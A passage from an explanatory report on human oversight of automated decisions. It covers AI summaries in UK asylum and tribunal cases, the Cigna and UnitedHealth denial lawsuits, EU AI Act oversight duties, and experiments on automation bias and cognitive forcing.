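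It is unfair that the Home Office keeps the summary from the applicant, who has the best chance of noticing an error in it. Mr Daoud knows that his cousin's death is the strongest part of his case, and would see in a minute that the summary leaves it out. The Home Office relies for corrections on the caseworker, who has the least chance of noticing the omission because finding it means reading the transcript closely enough to make the summary unnecessary.

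An AI summary works more like a report from a colleague who attended the interview than like the private notes officials have always made, which nobody expects them to send to claimants. A caseworker writes his own notes after reading or hearing the evidence and can usually remember what they leave out, but he may read the AI's summary before anything else. Fairness often requires an official to let someone respond to an adverse report before acting on it.

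The Home Office could also say that a refused claimant receives written reasons and can dispute them on appeal. That helps with mistakes that appear in the letter. If the caseworker wrote that Mr Daoud had contradicted himself about the number of men, he could explain the third man in the car. But if the letter does not mention his cousin's death, he cannot tell whether the caseworker disbelieved him, thought the death irrelevant or never read about it. He would need proof of the death in the first case, an argument for its relevance in the second and only the page number in the transcript in the third.

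Delay is a more serious objection. Sending every claimant a summary, translating it and waiting for comments would take far longer than the 23 minutes that the tool is supposed to save, and a longer wait can also harm claimants. At the end of 2024, more than 90,000 cases were waiting for a first decision, according to Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, and most claimants wait at least six months. The Home Office could limit the delay by sending the summary only to claimants whom a caseworker is inclined to refuse, since they have the most to lose from a mistake. It could give them a short deadline to point out factual errors without having to reopen the whole interview.

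Telling claimants that AI played a part would be easier still. Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, says in Open Rights Group's *New report* that someone who believes an AI system has made a mistake needs to know that officials used it and have a chance to challenge its output. Telling claimants that AI was used would not, by itself, give them that chance. Mr Daoud would need to see what the system wrote about him to have much reason to believe it had made a mistake.

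Claimants may have a further argument under the UK GDPR. The legal opinion raises the possibility that the Home Office breaches this law if it denies people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. The argument applies more clearly to false statements than to selective ones. Mr Daoud could ask the department to correct "two men came to the shop" to "three", but it is less clear that his data is inaccurate just because a summary gives more space to his four months in Italy than to his cousin's death.

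### Copilot in the immigration tribunals

A claimant who loses can appeal to a tribunal judge, who is independent of the Home Office. The judge may also begin with an AI summary. The judiciary has trained immigration judges to use a restricted version of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The tool can outline a case, summarise and index the evidence, and put events in order. It can also list the disputed issues and insert them into a template for the decision.

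The tribunals have a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, and judges must decide cases within two weeks of a hearing. In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, said that judges who use the AI summary tool arrive at hearings better prepared.

The judiciary bars judges from using AI for analysis and holds them solely responsible for their judgments. HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the tribunals, says the tool mainly transcribes decisions that judges dictate and does not help to analyse or weigh the evidence or arguments. The restricted version of the tool also deals with confidentiality. According to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools*, the Upper Tribunal said in a case about lawyers who had used AI that people could use closed tools such as Copilot to summarise documents without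 placing them in the public domain.

Summarising is hard to separate from analysis as cleanly as these rules do. Listing the disputed issues requires deciding what the parties disagree about. If Mr Daoud's lawyer argues that the caseworker both misunderstood his account and overlooked the cousin, but the tool records only a dispute about "credibility", the second argument may not get its own heading in the template. The judge might then rule on Mr Daoud's honesty without deciding whether the Home Office had considered his evidence.

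Judges can also ask the tool to compare a draft decision with the evidence and submissions and point out anything they have not addressed. This could be the tool's most valuable use, because it looks for omissions, which summarising can introduce. But it works only if the tool compares the draft with the original documents. If it uses a summary that left out a piece of evidence, it won't flag that the draft fails to address that evidence.

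An appeal still offers protection that the first decision lacks. Mr Daoud or his lawyer can read the refusal letter, send the judge a written argument and direct her to the page where he mentions his cousin. The Home Office can answer, and the judge can ask questions. Even if nobody shows Mr Daoud the AI's outline, he can point out what is missing before the judge decides.

That protection is weaker for someone without a lawyer, who may not know which facts matter in law or how to find them in a large bundle of documents. It may also weaken if Parliament changes the appeal system. In August 2026, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, warned in observations published by the Electronic Immigration Network that good legal representation would be even more essential if a new immigration and asylum bill led to appeals before adjudicators who were not legally qualified. An unrepresented claimant could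 then go through both stages without anyone pointing out what the summaries had left out.

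## Insurance reviewers who sign automated denials

American health insurers generally pay only for care they consider medically necessary. In many states a doctor must review a claim before the insurer can deny it as medically unnecessary, so insurers employ doctors, known as medical directors, to review claims. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that his doctor ordered because he suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. In early 2022 Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, sent him a denial letter signed by one of its medical directors, saying the test was not medically necessary.

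The medical director who signed the letter denied about 60,000 claims in a single month that year, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

### Three hundred thousand denials in two months

Van Terheyden's denial came from a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that qualified each one for payment. A computer compared the codes on a claim with the list, and claims that did not match went to a medical director for denial. PxDx follows a fixed rule that people wrote and does not learn from data, but it puts the reviewer in the same position as an AI's recommendation would.

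Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed automated denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Internal records showed that doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The medical director in van Terheyden's case denied 121,000 claims in two months, or about 3,000 a day over 40 working days. Even if she did nothing else for eight hours a day, she had less than ten seconds for each claim, and no doctor can read a medical file in that time. Giving all 300,000 claims five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for two months.

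The pathologists who saw an AI's figure examined the tissue and then gave the figure too much or too little weight. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors did not examine anything, so training them to resist automation bias would have made no difference.

The savings also depended on speed. An ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many cheap claims instead. In 2014 it added a test for nerve damage to the list, after a company presentation estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews of those claims would have cost more than they saved.

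Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so a director who opened files would have looked slower than colleagues who didn't.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because reviews took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, said it identified claims the company had a right to deny.

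Muney's defence works where a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses. In that case, comparing codes is enough to decide the claim and a doctor adds nothing, though the insurer should say that a computer decided. But medical necessity often depends on facts that the codes don't include. Van Terheyden's doctor had ordered the test to find out whether he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Giving reviewers more time does not help much if they only apply the same rule again.

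### The lawsuit against Cigna

A group of patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They allege that Cigna promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and then used PxDx to decide instead.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. It says medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

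The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna had promised a decision by a medical director and argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the system. Judge Dale Drozd replied that the promise cannot mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This is close to the majority's view in *Pintarich* that an outward act is not a decision unless someone has reached a conclusion. But a judge at this stage has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

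The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves because they had not identified any plan terms that entitled them to payment. Even if an insurer breaks its promise about who decides coverage, the plan may still not cover the test.

He also found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none existed for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence of it. They had to contradict a statement about records that Cigna held, whereas in the Amsterdam case Uber lost because it could not show what its own employees had done.

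By August 2026, only two of the original plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed filing their written arguments between 29 October 2026 and 15 March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was unlawful.

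### A predicted discharge date and a staff target

The second case concerns nursing-home care under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people. Patients who leave hospital after a fall or a stroke often need a few weeks of rehabilitation. naviHealth manages these stays for insurers, using a tool called nH Predict. At the start of a stay, the tool uses 4 million patient records to produce a report on the patient's likely outcome, according to MedCity News (2018). A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020.

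Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, report that the tool predicted a patient named Frances Walter would need 16.6 days. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, and it had hired naviHealth. Two days before the insurer denied payment, a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction in asserting that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. But a forecast based on other patients is not evidence of how well she had recovered by then.

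UnitedHealth patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. They also allege that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. For a prediction of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to the average across a caseload, a worker who let one patient stay three days longer would have had to cut three days from other patients' stays. A worker could still see that a patient was not ready to go home, but she might lose her job for acting on that judgement.

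UnitedHealth rejects this account. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who review each one individually. The company describes nH Predict as a care-planning tool. It also objected to handing over records of employees' pay and discipline as irrelevant, although they could help show whether the alleged target existed.

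Even if only doctors deny care, a target for coordinators to match the prediction could affect which patients lose it. A coordinator under pressure to meet the target might send a doctor a case she would otherwise have approved. The doctor could review it honestly, and the patient would still face a risk of denial that another coordinator's patient in the same condition did not. An auditor who checked only the doctors' decisions would miss this.

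In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed all the claims except those based on contract. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose a wide range of documents. These include records of whether the technology was designed to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's case page, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the court allowed this disclosure because the claims depend on what the insurer had promised.

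On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a "filed-rate" defence, which bars damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs had objected that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. It has not ruled on whether nH Predict replaced the doctors' judgement or whether staff had the alleged targets.

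### What successful appeals reveal about other denials

The complaint against UnitedHealth says that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, and treats this as the tool's error rate. The chair of a congressional committee was more cautious in a letter to Cigna reported by ProPublica. She cited a reversal rate of about 80% for prior authorisations (requests for approval before treatment). She wrote that if the figures at all reflected Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx was probably leaving patients to pay for care their insurance should cover.

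A high reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, but it describes only the people who appealed. They may have had stronger cases than the rest, better doctors, or more money at stake. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, and patients appeal 50 of the denials and win 40. The reversal rate is 80%. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate among all 1,000 denials depends on the 950 that nobody appealed.

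| Share of the 950 unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4% |
| 10% | 135 | 13.5% |
| 50% | 515 | 51.5% |
| All | 990 | 99% |

The same 80% is therefore consistent with an insurer that is nearly always right and one that is nearly always wrong. Appeal results are also imperfect evidence. A patient may win because her doctor sent a document the insurer never received. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal even though he was right. To estimate the error rate, someone independent of the insurer would have to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

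The insurer has little financial reason to commission that review. If each of the 1,000 denials saves $135, the insurer pays the 40 successful appellants a total of $5,400 and keeps $129,600. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that it made economic sense for an insurer to deny all such claims and see which ones came back on appeal.

### Who answers for a denial

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. If it then harms someone, neither can fairly be blamed, and nobody else is left to blame.

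PxDx creates no such gap, because people at Cigna wrote the list and estimated how many extra denials the nerve test would produce before they added it. nH Predict comes closer to creating one, because its predictions come from millions of records and no person chose 16.6 days for Walter. But the prediction could not end her coverage until somebody acted on it. If the alleged target existed, a manager chose it and could have withdrawn it.

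The philosopher Deborah Johnson made a more general reply to Matthias in 2015. She argued that whether anyone is responsible for a machine's behaviour depends on the arrangements people make around it, and that people can refuse to use a machine that nobody will answer for. On this view, whoever sets the workload and targets and chooses the tool remains answerable for the results, even if they can't predict a particular output.

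In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that blame for an automated system's failures can wrongly fall on the human nearest to the system. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left them to fly the plane.

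The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter fits this description in some respects. Her name is on the denial, and ProPublica published her denial totals. Cigna's defence in court also depends on doctors having made the decisions, although by the former employees' account the company had left them no means of making them.

But she had far more time to notice the problem than a pilot in an emergency. If the reporting is right, she signed thousands of denials a day for months and must have known she was not reading the files. It is fair to hold her responsible for signing letters that led patients to believe a doctor had considered their claims, but not for missing a fact in a file she had no time to open. How much we should blame her depends partly on whether she objected and what she would have risked by refusing.

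Cigna has a much weaker excuse. It wrote the list, designed the batch approvals and tracked the doctors' speed every month, so it could not plausibly claim not to know how little time they spent. If the allegations are true, the company bears most of the responsibility, and a doctor's signature does not reduce it, because the company arranged for doctors to sign this way. The manager who gave Ms Hale's reviewer ten minutes is in a similar position, although that was enough time for the reviewer to read one letter.

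A vendor's responsibility depends on what it supplies. A company that sells only a prediction should answer for the prediction's accuracy and for warning buyers about its limits. naviHealth also employs the coordinators and doctors who use its tool, so it has to answer for their working conditions. An insurer that hires naviHealth still owes its patients a proper decision. Security Health Plan owed Walter that decision even though it paid another company to manage her stay. The distinction between insurer and vendor matters less for UnitedHealth, because the vendor belongs to the same group.

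So far, the patients in both lawsuits have sued the companies and not the doctors. The doctors have not been blamed for the automated denials, at least in the legal claims.

### Laws that reserve the decision for a clinician

California already had a rule that only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and the patients suing Cigna rely on it. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the denials, but Drozd rejected this for the same reason as before. He added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

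SB 1120, a state law in force since January 2025, is more explicit. An AI system, algorithm or "other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This wording would apply to PxDx whether or not it counts as an algorithm. A doctor who saw only the codes would struggle to comply, because the codes do not contain the patient's history.

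SB 1120 does not set a minimum review time or limit how many cases a doctor handles. An insurer could give its doctors the full file but too little time to read it, and a patient would again have to prove what happened in a review she never saw. The law also does not cover many of the people in these cases. Federal law generally exempts employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves from state insurance rules, and it overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

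Before a Medicare Advantage insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. Since 2024, the insurer has also had to base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. Under guidance issued that February by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, an insurer may use a tool like nH Predict to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition. CMS also holds insurers responsible for their contractors' work.

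Since January 2026, CMS has required Medicare Advantage insurers, among others, to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation and to publish the share of requests they approve, refuse and approve after an appeal. Patients can use the reasons to contest a refusal, but the published shares leave it uncertain how many unappealed denials were wrong, as in the example of 1,000 claims.

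CMS also began a trial called WISeR in traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, which had required little prior authorisation. In six states, technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, but the clinicians work for these companies, which earn a share of the money their reviews save. CMS adjusts the payments according to quality measures, which may discourage careless refusals, but the companies can still earn more when their clinicians refuse treatment.

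## The EU's human oversight duty and what supervision can achieve

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, law enforcement, migration, the courts and access to essential services, so an agency like Ms Hale's would have to comply if it were in the EU. The duty falls on both the provider, which develops or supplies the system (Article 14), and the deployer, which uses it (Article 26).

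### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

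The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

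Ms Hale's reviewer could override the score, but he could not interpret it correctly because he did not understand that it predicted a return to work.

The item on automation bias applies especially to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. It requires only that overseers can stay aware of this bias, and that awareness may not help much. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for example, still discriminated when they used a biased system that came with a warning. A provider might try to comply by adding a similar warning to the screen.

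Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system, according to the Act's preamble as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The rule doesn't stop both from seeing the system's match before they compare the faces, so the match can bias both towards the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

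### What the deployer must do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. They must also tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

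Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Ms Hale could argue that a reviewer with ten minutes lacks the "necessary support", but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

The articles also do not specify how a regulator should check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether overseers are effective. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for recruiters, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the interface helps reduce automation bias. These questions are useful, but an employer could answer them all without knowing how many of the system's errors its staff catch.

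### Later dates and existing systems

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. A July 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and a need for more guidance.

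The Act is more lenient towards systems already in use. According to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it covers a high-risk system on the market or in service before the relevant date only if the system's design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that introduced its scoring system in 2026 could therefore have until 2030, while a bank might never have to comply with these duties for an older system it never significantly changed.

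The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, organisations no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI sufficiently, but only to support them in developing that understanding. Article 26 still requires competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

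Green concluded that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption behind these policies, that people can oversee algorithms reliably. An organisation can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Reviewers with real discretion often override outputs they should have accepted. Where policies call for "meaningful" involvement, reviewers are generally supposed to have the authority to disagree, understand the system and avoid relying on it too much, which is close to what Article 14 requires. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

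Human oversight is difficult partly because an agency usually buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Staff can also find it harder to judge whether a prediction is right than to make one themselves.

Green also finds that oversight policies make faulty tools seem acceptable and shift blame to the people who operate them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Green holds the police leadership and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because the leadership chose to use the system and the vendors chose to sell it.

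Green would make agencies justify a tool before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable at all, that the tool has passed rigorous tests and that it suits the decision. The more a decision depends on discretion, the smaller the tool's role should be. If the agency wants people to oversee the tool, it would also have to test whether they can, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. He bases the proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

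Ms Hale's agency would probably fail at the first stage. Assessing her capacity for work takes discretion, and the system predicts something else. When a decision needs discretion and the tool is not trustworthy, Green recommends that people decide without the tool.

### What defenders of human review can reply

Allegheny County defends its child-protection tool partly by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their own discretion. The field evidence gives this some support. The county's screeners overrode many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and the Dane County judge made fewer errors than the risk tool would have made alone. These officials had information that the tools lacked, so Green's finding is more convincing for reviewers who see little beyond the output than for reviewers in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias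 seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Defenders can also say that review serves more than accuracy, because Ms Hale may be owed a hearing too. Green accepts that ethical and contextual judgements about individuals need a human, but replies that a reviewer who defers to the tool does not make those judgements. A law that counts such a reviewer as a safeguard therefore does not secure her an accurate decision or a hearing.

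Testing a tool before using it also delays any benefit it would bring. Suppose officials wrongly decide 60 of every 1,000 cases on their own, but would wrongly decide only 35 with the tool. For every 1,000 cases they decide alone during testing, 25 more people suffer a mistake. Green's default of leaving decisions to humans is therefore not automatically the safe choice. But the agency cannot know whether the tool would reduce mistakes until it has tested it, and the tool could just as easily increase them by as much.

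Green does not want to remove human reviewers, which narrows the disagreement. He wants agencies to prove that the reviewers are effective before relying on them. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, but it does not expressly require anyone to provide that proof.

### Tracking and tracing

Green complains that none of the policies he surveyed defines "meaningful" oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two conditions for meaningful human control proposed by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. The second, tracing, requires that behaviour to be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it, and who can therefore be held responsible.

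Tracking means that the outcome would change if the relevant facts did. The law gives Ms Hale a benefit if she cannot work enough, and her physiotherapist's remark that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes is a reason to grant it. If that remark would change neither the score nor the reviewer's decision, the process fails to track the reasons the law makes relevant.

Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. Cigna's list of tests and diagnoses closely tracked the company's interest in not paying certain claims. If that were enough, the company would have had full control of a process that ignored patients' medical needs. When a decision concerns someone's rights, the reasons that count should be those in the law or contract that grants those rights.

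Tracing fails at Ms Hale's agency because no one both understood the score and had influence over its use. The developers knew the system predicted a return to work but did not control how the agency used the score. The manager controlled the queue but may never have asked what the score meant. The reviewer could change the outcome but misunderstood the score. The agency could meet the condition by requiring the manager to learn what the system predicts before setting the queue, and to answer for the results.

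Neither condition requires a person to review every case. A manager who understood a simple, well-tested rule and could change it might satisfy both without reading any files. The two conditions are therefore more useful for identifying who should answer for a decision than for establishing whether the affected person had a hearing.

### Why an override rate cannot show whether oversight works

Suppose an AI system makes recommendations in 1,000 cases, and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 15 of these errors and accept all the remaining recommendations, so 35 people receive the wrong decision.

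The agency knows that its reviewers overrode 15 recommendations, or 1.5%. It does not know that there were 50 errors to find. The number of people wrongly treated is

AI errors − errors corrected + correct recommendations overturned

and the override rate reveals none of these three numbers. Four offices that each handle 1,000 cases could report the same rate with very different results.

| Office | AI errors | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Override rate | People wrongly treated |
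|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 15 | 0 | 1.5% | 35 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1.5% | 0 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 10 | 1.5% | 55 |
| D | 200 | 15 | 0 | 1.5% | 185 |

A target for overrides could lead to more people being wrongly treated. Under some guidance in Green's survey, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often. If office A responded by telling its reviewers to override 5% of recommendations, they would have to change 35 more. If they chose these at random from the ones they had accepted, they would correct about one more error and overturn about 34 correct recommendations. The number of people wrongly treated would rise from 35 to about 68.

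To find out how many decisions are wrong, office A could choose 200 of its 1,000 cases at random and give the files to experienced officials who have seen neither the AI's output nor the first decision. The sample should contain about seven wrong decisions. If the second officials were always right, they would disagree with those seven, and the office could estimate that 3.5% of all its decisions, or 35, were wrong. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be from about 15 to 70, but the office would still learn far more than it could from its override rate.

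In practice, the second officials make mistakes too. If they were wrong in 5% of cases, the office would find about 16 disagreements instead of seven, and most would come from the second official's mistakes. A third official would have to settle each disagreement, preferably without knowing which decision had involved the AI. For questions like Ms Hale's capacity for work, even the third official may not be able to establish the right answer. The sample would still show whether officials who see the AI's output refuse more claims than officials who do not.

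Making 200 blind second decisions at 45 minutes each would take 150 hours, almost as long as the 167 hours reviewers spend on all 1,000 cases at ten minutes each. The second decisions would also correct only the errors in the sample, so about 28 people would still have the wrong decision unless the agency used what it learned to look for similar mistakes.

A second reviewer for every case would catch more errors as they happen. If each reviewer independently caught 30% of the AI's errors, two would catch 51%, and about 25 people would be wrongly treated instead of 35. But if the second reviewer sees the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, the two may miss the same errors, so the improvement could be much smaller.

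Blind second decisions are one of several methods that an agency could use to supervise its reviewers.

| Method | How it could help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI | The reviewer forms and records an independent view | Someone must read every file in full |
| Cognitive forcing | An interruption discourages quick agreement | Slower work and frustrated staff |
| Links to source material | The reviewer can check a statement quickly | Building and testing the links |
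| Blind second decisions | Another official finds errors that the first accepted | Many hours of skilled work |
| Planted errors | The agency learns what share of errors reviewers catch | Deceiving staff, and safeguards to stop planted errors taking effect |
| Logging | The agency can see what reviewers opened | Monitoring staff closely |
| Protected time | Reviewers can read the evidence | More staff or longer waits |
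| Notice and appeal | The affected person can point out mistakes | Time and effort for someone already harmed |

### Making reviewers think before they agree

Cognitive forcing means deliberately interrupting a person's quick judgement to make them think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include using checklists and requiring doctors to consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

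In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared different ways of showing people an AI's suggestions. They analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note about its confidence. The rest were in "forcing" conditions, where they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

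| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced participants' reliance on wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse than people without an AI on questions where the suggestion was wrong. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so there is no clear evidence that answering first worked better than waiting.

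Forcing barely changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five points when the AI was right. The veterinary radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's output showed a similar trade-off.

An agency with a more accurate system might therefore make fewer correct decisions if it used forcing in every case. In the example of 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in only 50. If the effects were the same as in the meal experiment, forcing would lead to about ten more correct decisions among those 50 and about 48 fewer among the other 950. Reviewing benefit claims is very different from choosing ingredients, so the real effects could be much better or worse. But the calculation suggests using forcing in the cases where errors are most common or most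 harmful, such as refusals that contradict a doctor's letter.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods were especially ineffective for participants who did not enjoy demanding mental work. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles language models play in decisions, cites research suggesting that forcing can increase automation bias in some settings. It also mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings.

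An agency should not choose between designs by asking staff which they prefer. In the meal experiment, participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately.

Unlike a delay or an extra click, deciding before seeing the AI's score leaves a record. If Ms Hale's reviewer had written down his own figure first, the agency could calculate how much weight he gave the AI's score and ask him what in the file had changed his mind. If reading every file properly takes too long, the agency could require reviewers to decide first in a random sample of cases and compare the results with the rest.

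### Making the evidence easier to check

Explanations, a common remedy for overreliance on AI, often fail to reduce it. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out an answer independently.

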